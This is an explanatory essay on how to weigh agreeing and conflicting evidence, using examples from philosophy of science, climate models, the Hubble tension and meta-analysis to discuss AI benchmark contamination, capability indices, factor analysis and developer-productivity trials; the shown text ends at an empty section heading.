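In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron microscopes saw an unknown structure inside bacteria and named it the mesosome. They found it in more than one species, using several ways of preparing samples and both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think it was an artefact that the methods themselves created. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use the case to illustrate pseudorobustness, where methods agree but are not independent.

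Bayesians measure the strength of evidence by how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. They multiply the earlier odds of the hypothesis by this ratio. If the evidence is three times as probable when the hypothesis is true, even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Suppose two benchmarks, each with a pass mark, test whether an AI model can find security flaws in unfamiliar programs. A model with this ability passes each one 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 30% of the time, so a pass on either favours the hypothesis that the model has the ability by 3 to 1. If the results are independent once we know whether the model has the ability, the ratios multiply and two passes favour the hypothesis by 9 to 1. Two passes would then raise a prior probability of 50% to 90%.

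Suppose both benchmarks took their programs from one public website, and there is a 25% chance that the model saw the solutions in training. If it did, it passes both tests whatever its ability. If it did not, a model with the ability passes each test about 87% of the time, and a model without it about 7%. The overall pass rates for each test are still 90% and 30%, but the strength of the evidence from two passes changes.

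| Result | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one test | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 |
| Passes both, independent tests | 81% | 9% | 9 to 1 |
| Passes both, possible shared leak | 81% | 25% | 3.2 to 1 |

If the solutions may have leaked, the second pass adds almost no evidence of ability. A model without the ability that passes one test has usually seen the solutions, so it passes the other test too. A third pass on programs from the same website would slightly lower the odds that the model has the ability, to 2.95 to 1, because an able model that hasn't seen the solutions sometimes fails, so an unbroken run of passes begins to suggest a leak. Passing a third test of the usual strength that could not have leaked would raise the odds to about 9.6 to 1.

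The tests do not have to be independent in every way. As Stegenga and Menon point out, methods always share some background, and this does no harm if it is well established. Two coding benchmarks can safely use the same standard software to run programs, but they are less independent than they look if they share an AI judge whose errors are unknown.

Using different materials or theories isn't always enough either. Stegenga and Menon show that pieces of evidence can come from unrelated methods and each support a hypothesis, yet together support it less than one of them does alone. The multiplication is safe only if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result wouldn't help us predict the other.

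### When the evidence points both ways

If one independent test favours a hypothesis 3 to 1 and another counts against it 3 to 1, the results cancel, and someone who began with even odds still has even odds. Together the results neither support nor refute the hypothesis, so someone who had other good evidence for it has no reason to abandon that evidence.

A pass and a fail do not always cancel, however. In the example without a shared leak, a model with the ability fails a test 10% of the time, and a model without it fails 70% of the time. A fail therefore counts 7 to 1 against the ability, while a pass counts only 3 to 1 in favour. One pass and one fail together lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 30%. Counting the benchmarks on each side can give the wrong answer, even if all the benchmarks are equally good.

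This calculation needs probabilities that evaluators seldom know. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) also doubts that scientists usually have a principled way to combine different kinds of evidence. He accepts that agreement among independent methods is valuable, but argues that it is rare and that philosophers think otherwise because they study famous successes.

He describes two kinds of discordance. Evidence is inconsistent when one method supports a claim and another supports its denial. It is incongruent when the methods produce results so different in kind that it is unclear whether they agree, as when one study reports the size of an effect in mice and another reports doctors' impressions of their patients. Researchers need extra assumptions to compare such results, and those assumptions may be doubtful.

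Stegenga's example is the spread of influenza. Many doctors believed people caught it only through close contact, since outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it unless they had nursed a patient closely. Some virologists thought it could travel through the air. They pointed to an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane, where a map of the infected passengers' seats suggested airborne spread, and to mathematical models of sneezes. Animal studies gave mixed results, and there was no agreed rule for how many of them should outweigh years of clinical experience. Stegenga concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the difficulty.

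The philosopher Spencer Hey replied in *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2015), using examples from clinical research. Hey sees robustness as an aim of inquiry, so a disagreement shows researchers what they still need to explain. The studies he cites include trials of the antibiotic moxifloxacin against tuberculosis. One trial found it no better than an older drug after two months, and another found it better. Researchers also reported that patients in Africa took longer to clear the infection than patients elsewhere. Conditions such as location can make trials differ, and investigators can look for such differences in the next trial.

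Stegenga and Hey are partly answering different questions. Hey advises finding the cause of the disagreement. This is immediately useful to someone planning next month's tests, but someone who must decide today whether to release an AI model still needs to know what to believe. Stegenga's argument also applies less to some benchmark conflicts than to influenza, because evaluators can often rerun the same AI model with one condition changed, which researchers cannot do with an outbreak.

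Whether further research will settle a disagreement depends on its cause. *Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) distinguishes isolated mistakes, such as a mistyped number, from random noise and from bias, which pushes results in the same direction each time. Larger samples reduce noise but don't remove bias, so two groups that keep repeating their own experiments may disagree indefinitely.

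One of their cases comes from psychology. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age, such as "bingo". In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the result. They suggested that the effect appeared only when the experimenters knew which group each person was in. Researchers could test that suggestion by changing what the experimenters knew, but not by adding volunteers to either experiment.

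Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend tracing each result back through every step, from the conclusion to the raw data, using metadata (records of how researchers produced and processed the data). For a benchmark, the metadata are the evaluation conditions and the logs of each run.

### Why agreement among climate models proves little by itself

Climate modellers divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculate how heat, air and water move between the cells. Clouds are smaller than the cells, so modellers use approximate rules for them, and different groups choose different rules.

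The philosopher Wendy Parker asked in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) whether agreement among all the models is a good reason to believe their forecast. If scientists had good reason to think that at least one model was right, they would have equally good reason to believe a forecast all the models shared. Parker found no such reason for the models then in use, because scientists had not yet been able to check their long-range forecasts and had not chosen the models to cover every plausible way of representing the climate. Agreement would also be strong evidence if models were much more likely to agree on a true forecast than on a false one, but models with the same errors may agree on a false forecast too.

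She concluded that agreement alone did not show that a forecast was probably true, or justify much greater confidence in it. This does not count against the forecasts. Basic physics and measurements also give reason to expect that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and Lehtinen's indirect route uses that kind of evidence.

Climate models share errors partly because modelling groups borrow code from each other and learn from the same research. For example, two British models, HadGEM3 and UKESM1, and an Australian one, ACCESS-CM2, use closely related versions of a single atmosphere model. A plain average of all climate models therefore counts nearly the same atmosphere model three times.

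### The hot models

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. Scientists compare climate models through an international project, CMIP, in which every group runs the same experiments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used the project's fifth round, CMIP5, in its 2013 assessment and the sixth, CMIP6, in its 2021 one.

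| Source | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| CMIP5 models | 2.1 to 4.7°C |
| CMIP6 models | 1.8 to 5.6°C |
| IPCC 2013, likely range | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| IPCC 2021, likely range | 2.5 to 4°C |
| IPCC 2021, very likely range | 2 to 5°C |

"Likely" in these reports means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. The newer models' results varied more than the older ones' did, yet the IPCC narrowed its likely range from 3 degrees wide to 1.5 because it did not base the new range on the spread of the models.

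The average sensitivity also rose between the two rounds, from about 3.2°C to about 3.7°C. Much of the increase came from clouds. In many of the new models, low clouds outside the tropics shrink or thin more as the planet warms, so they reflect less sunlight. The three related models from Britain and Australia all have sensitivities of about 4.7°C or more.

Earlier IPCC reports had treated the models' own sensitivities as a line of evidence, but the 2021 report did not. It relied on the physics of clouds and other processes that strengthen or weaken warming, temperature measurements since the nineteenth century, evidence from ice ages and warm periods in the distant past, and relationships between sensitivity and observable features of today's climate. Its best estimate of sensitivity was 3°C. Models still contributed to several of these lines of evidence, so the lines were not fully independent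 of the models or of each other.

Evidence from outside the models also showed what was wrong with some of them. Several of the hottest models produced more warming in recent decades than thermometers recorded. CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5°C, simulated a much colder last ice age than the geological evidence allows. Researchers traced much of the problem to the way it handled ice in clouds, and a corrected version was less sensitive.

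The IPCC applied the same thinking to its temperature forecasts, adjusting the models' projections using past warming and its own estimate of sensitivity instead of averaging them. In a 2022 commentary in *Nature* on the "hot model" problem, Hausfather and colleagues warned that many other researchers were still using plain averages, which made some forecasts too warm. They suggested using only models whose shorter-term response to carbon dioxide falls in the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. This response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year.

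They also suggested a way to keep using the hot models. Researchers can ask what the world would be like at 2°C of warming, whenever that happens. A hot model may reach 2°C too early but still give a useful picture of rainfall or heatwaves at that temperature.

The IPCC based its limits on evidence other than the models' own sensitivities, and the limits apply to cool models as well as hot ones, so it was not simply ignoring inconvenient results. The lowest sensitivity in CMIP6, 1.8°C, is also outside the very likely range. The approach would be much weaker if scientists had chosen the limits after seeing which models they wanted to keep. It also gives less support to models that their makers adjusted to match past warming, since those models would match the record even if their forecasts were poor.

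The IPCC's 2021 ranges are still current, because its seventh assessment has not yet appeared. They count against the strongest version of Stegenga's claim. In 2020 Sherwood and colleagues combined physical understanding, the temperature record and past climates in one probability calculation, much like the multiplication of odds above, and found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. When they varied their assumptions, the 66% ranges stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. So scientists can combine very different kinds of evidence systematically, but doing so took a team of specialists and a good physical theory of how each kind relates to the same quantity. Evaluators of AI models have nothing comparable for most abilities.

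### Benchmarks with the same format, source or grader

As with climate models, nobody chose the full set of benchmarks to cover every way of testing an ability. Benchmark makers often reuse popular formats and convenient data, so agreement among ten benchmarks may be little stronger evidence than agreement among two. For the same reason, the spread of scores does not measure the uncertainty about a model's ability.

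Suppose a model scores about 85% on each of four programming benchmarks and 45% on a fifth. The first four take their tasks from the same public software projects and use automated tests to grade the answers. The fifth uses a company's private code, and engineers grade the answers. The average is 77%, but that figure depends mostly on how many benchmarks happen to use public code. Treating the first four scores as independent evidence would repeat the mistake of counting one atmosphere model three times.

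Tests can also agree because they share a format, as Desai and colleagues found. If three multiple-choice tests all suggest that a model understands contract law, a test with written answers would add more evidence than a fourth multiple-choice test.

Automated graders need the same scrutiny. If one AI judge marks five benchmarks and gives higher marks to long answers, a wordy model will do well on all five. Replacing the judge with another AI model is a useful check, but both may have learned the same bias from similar training data. Having people mark a sample of the answers is a more independent check, as long as they don't see the judge's marks first.

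Knowing what benchmarks share also helps when they disagree. A flaw that affects two benchmarks equally can't explain a gap between their scores, so evaluators should first examine how the benchmarks differ. If both use the same judge but only one takes its tasks from public code, evaluators should check whether those tasks leaked into the model's training data before they check the judge. The judge could still cause the gap if its errors affect one kind of task more than the other.

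The treatment of the hot models suggests using outside evidence to judge conflicting benchmarks. METR did something like this when it asked software maintainers to review code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In the example with five benchmarks, a company could ask its engineers to review the model's changes to a new set of private programs. If they accept about half, the 45% score is the better guide to that company's work, no matter how many benchmarks report 85%.

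The four public benchmarks might still be useful for comparing models. If leaks and lenient tests raise every model's score by about the same amount, the difference between two models' scores can be roughly right even though both are too high. Evaluators would have to check that assumption, since a model that has memorised more of the public code would gain more from the leaks.

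## Combining scores into one number or keeping them apart

Once evaluators have discarded the faulty scores and judged how far to trust the rest, they must decide how to report them. They can calculate a capability index, which is one number per model estimated from its scores on many benchmarks, or give a score profile, which lists the scores separately. Physicists and medical researchers face a similar choice when several studies of one quantity give different values, and have developed rules for it.

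### How to pool measurements that disagree

The usual method is a weighted mean, which gives precise measurements more influence. If a measurement x has a standard error s, its weight is w = 1/s², so halving the error quadruples the weight. The pooled value is

x̄ = Σwx / Σw,

and its standard error is 1/√Σw.

This method assumes that every study measured the same true value and that the results differ only by chance. The statistician William Cochran devised a check on that assumption, known as Q:

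Q = Σw(x − x̄)².

If N independent measurements differ only by chance, Q should average N − 1. A much larger Q means that somebody has underestimated an error or that the studies did not measure the same thing.

Medical researchers often convert Q into I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

I² = (Q − (N − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative.

People often describe I² as the share due to real differences between studies, but a hidden bias in one study raises it too.

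Particle physicists enlarge the error instead. In the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), a standard reference work, the editors multiply the standard error of the pooled value by a scale factor, S = √(Q / (N − 1)), when S is greater than 1. They assume that at least one experiment's reported error is too small. Since they don't know which, they enlarge all the errors by the same factor, which leaves the pooled value unchanged. When Q / (N − 1) is very large, they may decide not to use the average at all. Erler and Ferro-Hernandez (2020), in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, propose a more general method that allows for unknown systematic effects.

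### Two rates of cosmic expansion

The Hubble constant is the present rate at which the universe expands, measured in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years). One method gives 67.4 ± 0.5 and another gives 73.0 ± 1.0. A galaxy 100 megaparsecs away would recede at 6,740 kilometres per second at the first rate and 7,300 at the second.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
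|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 / 0.5² and 1 / 1.0² | 4 and 1 |
| Pooled value | (4 × 67.4 + 1 × 73.0) / 5 | 68.5 |
| Standard error | 1 / √5 | 0.447 |
| Q | 4 × 1.12² + 1 × 4.48² | 25.1 |
| I² | 24.1 / 25.1 | 96% |
| Scale factor | √(25.1 / 1) | 5.01 |
| Scaled error | 0.447 × 5.01 | 2.2 |

The pooled value of 68.5 ± 0.4 looks more precise than either measurement, but neither supports it, since it is 2.2 standard errors above the first and 4.5 below the second. Widening the error to ± 2.2 represents the uncertainty more fairly but doesn't make 68.5 a better estimate. Q is also 25 times its expected value, which is large enough for the Particle Data Group's rules to allow physicists to drop the average.

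Another common method, the random-effects model, assumes that the true values vary and estimates how much. In its usual form, it gives 70.1 ± 2.8. The pooled value differs by 1.6 even though the data are the same, which suggests that the choice of method matters more here than the measurements do.

I² has its own weakness, because it depends on the precision of the measurements as well as on the gap between them. If both errors were five times as large, the gap would still be 5.6, but Q would be about 1 and I² about zero.

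The figures of 67.4 and 73.0 are rounded from results in *The Hubble tension*, a review of the dispute by Cai and Wang (2026). The lower value comes from the cosmic microwave background, light from when the universe was about 380,000 years old. Slightly warmer and cooler patches in this light have a typical angular size. The standard model of cosmology gives their actual size, and cosmologists can then work out how far the light has travelled and how fast the universe must be expanding now. The higher value comes from the distances and speeds of fairly nearby galaxies and does not depend on that account of the early universe.

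If both measurements are accurate, the standard model of cosmology is wrong or incomplete. Cosmologists report both values because the gap between them is evidence about that model, and averaging them would hide the gap.

The disagreement is larger in more recent figures. In *The Local Distance Network*, Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025) combined many local methods and got 73.50 ± 0.81. They compared this with 67.24 ± 0.35 from three sets of microwave observations, a gap of 7.1 standard errors. Pooling the two gives 68.2 ± 0.3, or ± 2.3 after scaling. The scaled error is no smaller than it was for the older measurements, even though both new ones are more precise, because it depends mainly on the gap.

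Another method combines the spacing of galaxies with the amounts of light elements formed just after the Big Bang. It gives 68.51 ± 0.58, almost exactly the old pooled value. This match is a coincidence and does not support the average. The method relies on the same standard model, and its result is still 5.0 standard errors below the local one. *Cracks in the Standard Cosmological Model* (2026) notes that all measurements that use early-universe information and assume this model favour a lower rate.

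Astronomers do pool local measurements with one another. *Hubble tension* (2026) describes these measurements as a network because they share many calibrations. Casertano and colleagues allowed for the shared errors and voted on which methods to use in their main estimate before calculating anything. They then found that removing either of two important types of star had little effect on the result, and that replacing one kind of exploding star with measurements of whole galaxies changed it by less than 0.1.

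Ignoring a shared error makes a pooled result look more precise than it is. Suppose two measurements each have an independent error of 0.8 and a shared calibration error of 0.6, for a total of 1.0 each. Averaging them reduces the independent part to 0.57 but leaves the shared 0.6 unchanged, so the average has an error of 0.82. Someone who treated the two measurements as independent would report 0.71.

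The two expansion rates might both be right, each for its own region. *The local void model for the Hubble and BAO tensions* (2026) treats the disagreement as one between the local rate and estimates from farther away. If our galaxy lay in an unusually empty region, its neighbours would recede faster than average. Cai and Wang reply that no such void is large and empty enough to explain the whole gap.

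Averaging conflicting values can sometimes give a reasonable answer. Cai and Wang recall an earlier dispute in which astronomers argued for a Hubble constant of either 50 or 100. The midpoint, 75, is much closer to today's values than either side was. But nobody could have known this from the two numbers alone, and astronomers made progress by finding the faults in their distance measurements.

The Particle Data Group also notes that an outlier is sometimes right and the main cluster of results wrong. The editors cite a study by Barry Taylor, who found that this was not rare and that deciding which data to include mattered more than the averaging method. When different analyses of the same data give different answers, the editors often quote a range instead of an average. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol are a similar case, and averaging them would mix three different claims.

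### From benchmark scores to a capability index

A weighted mean makes even less sense for scores from different benchmarks. If each test had 100 tasks, the model that scored 88% on questions about a printed table and 35% on reports from untidy files would have a precision-weighted mean of 71%, with a scaled error of 25 points. The first score gets more than twice the weight of the second only because chance variation is smaller near 100%, which is unrelated to how much each test reveals about data analysis. There is also no reason to expect the two scores to be equal, since one test may be harder.

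An index deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive, uses a formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. Desai and colleagues applied the same formula, without the slope, to single questions. Here it predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark.

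Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared this way if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

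The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65, so the formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The published index rescales the capability numbers to make them easier to read.

The formula can show how much of a gap comes from difficulty. Suppose the table questions have a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, and the reports have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.

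| Capability | Predicted score, table questions | Predicted score, reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 50% |

A model that scores 88% on questions about tables and 50% on writing reports fits a single capability value perfectly, despite the 38-point gap. A model that scores 88% and 35% does not, because the first score implies a capability of 2.0 and the second 1.4. The best compromise is about 1.73, which predicts scores of 81% and 43%. Anyone who sees only this index will therefore expect worse answers about tables and better reports than the model produces.

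Real scores fit the formula fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted on average for about 81% of the variation between models (R² = 0.81). The index also tracked METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data.

Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found a second pattern he called "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

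### Two models with the same index

An index can hide a lot. In an invented example, two models take four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing programs | 85% | 35% |
| Writing programs | 75% | 45% |
| Reading charts | 45% | 75% |
| Locating photographs | 35% | 85% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Capability | 2.4 | 2.4 |

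When all the benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the best estimate of a model's capability is the one that predicts its average score. Models A and B both average 60%, so both have an estimated capability of 2.4, although a software firm should clearly choose A and a mapping firm should choose B. A third model that scored 60% on every test would also have an estimated capability of 2.4.

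The tie also depends on how the benchmarks are divided. Suppose the makers of the repair benchmark publish it as two equally difficult halves, and each model scores the same on both. Model A's average rises to 65% and its estimated capability to 2.6, while Model B's fall to 55% and 2.2, even though neither model's answers have changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their method uses whole-benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions.

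An index also has the faults of the scores it combines. Many of the results that Ho and colleagues took from outside sources came from running different models in different harnesses. If one company's models have mostly run in better harnesses, the index will count part of that advantage as capability.

### Whether one dimension is enough

Researchers use factor analysis to investigate how many abilities a set of tests measures. They look for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between the tests. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the two are linked. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

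Kearns used this method on the scores of 4,395 models in 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. Five factors met a standard criterion for keeping them, but one accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. That factor correlated with model size, with an R² of 0.474. Kearns argues that it is mainly a stand-in for size and not a general ability.

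He then fitted a model that included size explicitly, and he also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near 0% and 100%. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. When he used the transformed scores without including size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore explains the split, and adding size contributed very little to it, so the result does little to support his argument.

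A factor that correlates with model size can still be an ability. Larger models may score higher because they are more capable, just as older children do better on most school tests even though the tests measure more than age. Size also explains less than half of the variation in the factor (R² = 0.474).

Kearns also tested his model by predicting scores on tasks he had left out. On 12 of the 19 groups, it beat a simpler method that summarised the scores without allowing for measurement error. But the difference in average error could easily be due to chance.

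Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined newer models, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Zhu calls four of the 12 benchmarks economic because they imitate paid work: professional tasks, tasks in a computer terminal, banking workflows and tool use. The main analysis covered the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

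Zhu compared the data with random numbers to decide how many factors to keep. Each possible factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how many benchmarks' worth of variation it captures, so the eigenvalues for 12 benchmarks add up to 12.

| | Observed eigenvalue | Level that random data rarely exceed |
|---|---|---|
| First factor | 9.53 | 1.79 |
| Second factor | 0.91 | 1.57 |

Only the first factor meets the rule for keeping factors. Zhu's figure of 74.5% for the first factor's share of the common variance comes from an analysis that extracted three factors anyway. With only one factor, the share would be 100% by definition. The squared loadings of the three factors add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, for a total of 10.45, and 7.79 / 10.45 is 74.5%.

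The first factor tracked the models' release dates, with an R² of 0.505. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that drop included zero. The adjustment may also remove real progress, since newer models are usually better.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu chose in advance. They did group together on one factor when the analysis was forced to produce three. But a broad-knowledge benchmark loaded on that factor at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" is a doubtful name for the factor.

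Zhu then tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other 11, first using the models' average score and then using three factors. Zhu used ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and keeps the weights small, and tested the predictions on models left out of the fitting. Using three factors was slightly more accurate, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) and raising R² from 0.77 to 0.81. If models' scores on a benchmark typically differed from its average by 10 points, the typical prediction error would fall from 4.7 points to 4.3.

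A second linear method gave nearly the same gain, but the result reversed with two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups and predict from each group. With these, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. Tree methods need more data than linear ones, and they predicted less accurately here even from the average score, so 96 configurations may have been too few for them. Still, the reversal means the finding needs checking on new data.

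### How two tests of validity can disagree

Zhu's structural test detected no separate economic factor, but one number was not enough in the predictive test. Both results can be right, because a second skill can affect scores too little to count as a separate factor and still improve predictions.

Suppose general ability accounts for 75% of the variance in each of 12 benchmark scores. Four of the benchmarks also depend on a second skill, which accounts for another 10% of the variance in their scores. The remaining variance is specific to each benchmark. Scores on any two of those four benchmarks then correlate at 0.85, and scores on any other pair correlate at 0.75.

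| Test | Result for the invented benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Second eigenvalue | 0.45, far below the 1.57 needed |
| R² for one of the four, using the average of the other 11 | 0.777 |
| R² using separate averages for the two groups | 0.814 |
| Reduction in mean squared error | 0.037 |

In this example, the second skill is real, and the predictive test detects it with the same gain that Zhu found, but the structural test misses it. Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to the small sample, which makes the structural test harder to pass. But a larger sample would not be enough, because the eigenvalue needed for a second factor falls towards 1 as the sample grows and never goes below it, and Zhu's second eigenvalue was 0.91.

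The example also gives a reason to doubt that Zhu found an economic skill. A skill that affects only four benchmarks should hardly help predict the other eight, and in the example it reduces their error by 0.004. Zhu found an average reduction of 0.048 on those eight, which is larger than the reduction on the four economic benchmarks. The benchmarks may share several small skills that have little to do with which ones are labeled economic.

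Part of the gain may not require a second dimension. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, and a single index with better weights might also have predicted the scores more accurately. Zhu tried one other single index, the first factor, but it predicted much worse than the average, so its result doesn't rule out a better-weighted index.

The predictive test also kept three economic benchmarks in the data when predicting the fourth, so it can't show whether economic benchmarks as a group add anything to the academic ones. Zhu acknowledges this and suggests withholding the whole group or checking the scores against performance in real jobs.

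### When to give an index, a profile or neither

An index is a fair summary when the question is broad and the model's separate scores are close to those the index predicts. It suits questions such as how fast AI systems are improving, or roughly how a new model compares with one from two years ago that was evaluated on different tests. The high R² values in Ho and colleagues' work support this use, and so does Zhu's finding that a plain average predicts most of the variation in economic scores. Publishing the largest differences between predicted and actual scores beside the index would let readers judge how well it fits a particular model.

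A profile of separate scores is necessary for a firm choosing a model for a particular job, and for anyone comparing models with nearly equal indexes, because the models' individual strengths may matter more than the small difference in the total. If much of the first factor tracks release date, an index will easily separate this year's models from last year's but may be little help in comparing two models released in the same month.

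Safety decisions also usually call for a profile of separate scores. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of finding security flaws and 30% on each of nine unrelated tests. Its average is 36%, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks should look at the 90%, because low scores on history or poetry don't make the model less dangerous.

A profile can also mislead by presenting overlapping results as separate. The 12 benchmarks in Zhu's study had an average correlation of 0.79, so many of them gave much the same information. A profile is easier to interpret if it groups benchmarks whose past scores were correlated and gives an uncertainty for each group. Given Desai and colleagues' findings, labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" look like a poor basis for the groups.

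Evaluators should leave a score distorted by a technical fault out of both averages and profiles of separate scores. They should do the same with two scores for one ability that differ by 50 points when nobody can find the cause. An average would suggest a middling ability that no evidence supports, and listing the scores under separate headings would suggest two abilities when there may be only one ability and a mistake. The evaluators should publish both results with their test conditions, say that the general claim is unsupported, and leave the summary blank until a new test explains the gap.

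## Running a deciding test and reporting the verdict

When evaluators cannot tell from existing scores why two evaluations disagree, they need a new test whose result would depend on which of the remaining explanations is right. Often the two evaluations differed in several ways. Suppose one laboratory tested a model on the 100 software bugs in set A with a harness that keeps the full history of the model's work, and the model fixed 78%. Another laboratory tested it on the 100 bugs in set B with a harness that deletes old messages, and it fixed 40%. The 38-point gap could come from the tasks, the harness or both.

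### Crossing tasks with harnesses

A crossed design tests every combination of the conditions that might explain the conflicting results. There are four combinations here, and the laboratories have run two. They next run set A with the short-memory harness, and the model repairs 80%.

| | Short-memory harness | Long-memory harness |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80% | 78% |
| Set B | 40% | not yet run |

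Changing the harness made almost no difference on set A, but that may have been because the bugs in set A are so quick to repair that the short-memory harness never deletes anything. The laboratories can't tell whether the tasks or the harness explain the conflict until they run set B with the long-memory harness. If the score rises to 76%, the harness explains it, because the two sets are only 2 points apart when both have the longer memory. If the score stays at 42%, the tasks explain it, because set B is still 36 points behind with the same harness.

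Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one condition depends on another. To measure it here, subtract the change on set A from the change on set B:

- If set B scores 76%: (76 − 40) − (78 − 80) = 38 points
- If set B scores 42%: (42 − 40) − (78 − 80) = 4 points

If we treat the four results as independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance could easily produce an interaction of 4 points but not one of 38.

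With a score of 42%, the 95% interval for the change on set B would run from about −12 to +16 points, so the harness could still account for part of the original gap. The result also would not show what makes set B harder. To find out, the laboratories would have to vary the tasks, for example by moving some of the bugs into smaller programs.

The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, including the model version, budget and scoring rule. If some of the results are months old, the laboratories should rerun one of those tests to check that the hosting company hasn't altered the service.

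### Writing down the prediction first

The laboratories can avoid an argument over the result by agreeing in advance what each score will mean, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. If set B scored 59%, for example, people who blamed the harness could point to the 19-point rise, and people who blamed the tasks could point to the 19 points still missing. The laboratories might decide that 66% or more will be evidence that the harness was responsible, 52% or less that the tasks were, and anything in between that both matter.

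These limits suit a set of 100 bugs. If the model's true rate is 76%, it has about a 99% chance of scoring at least 66%, and if its true rate is 42%, it has about a 98% chance of scoring no more than 52%. With 20 bugs, either true rate would produce a score between the limits about one time in six, and the laboratories could mistake a chance result for evidence of a mixed cause.

A good explanation also predicts which tasks will improve. Suppose the run records show that the model's history exceeded the short-memory harness's limit on 50 of the 100 bugs in set B. The model repaired 5 of those and 35 of the other 50. If lost history is the problem, the model should repair many more of the first group with the long-memory harness, and about the same number of the second. A similar improvement in both groups would suggest some other difference between the harnesses, such as better tools.

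Public records of evaluations seldom include such predictions. Reuel and colleagues provide a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers file before a test, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection. The field is part of a new format they created, so the empty entries probably understate how often researchers preregister their tests.

### A trial with working programmers

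A crossed design can explain a gap between two benchmark scores, but many people want to know whether a model helps with real work. Trials can test this directly by comparing how people perform with and without AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these trials human uplift studies and note that they increasingly inform decisions about deploying AI.

The best-known trial in programming is now dated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks they planned to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task.

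The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the results in minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
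| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the programmers 19% slower (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. Comparing average times directly would have given a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for this using the programmers' own predictions.

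This result seemed to conflict with the benchmarks. According to METR (2026), the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

### Why the trial and the benchmarks disagreed

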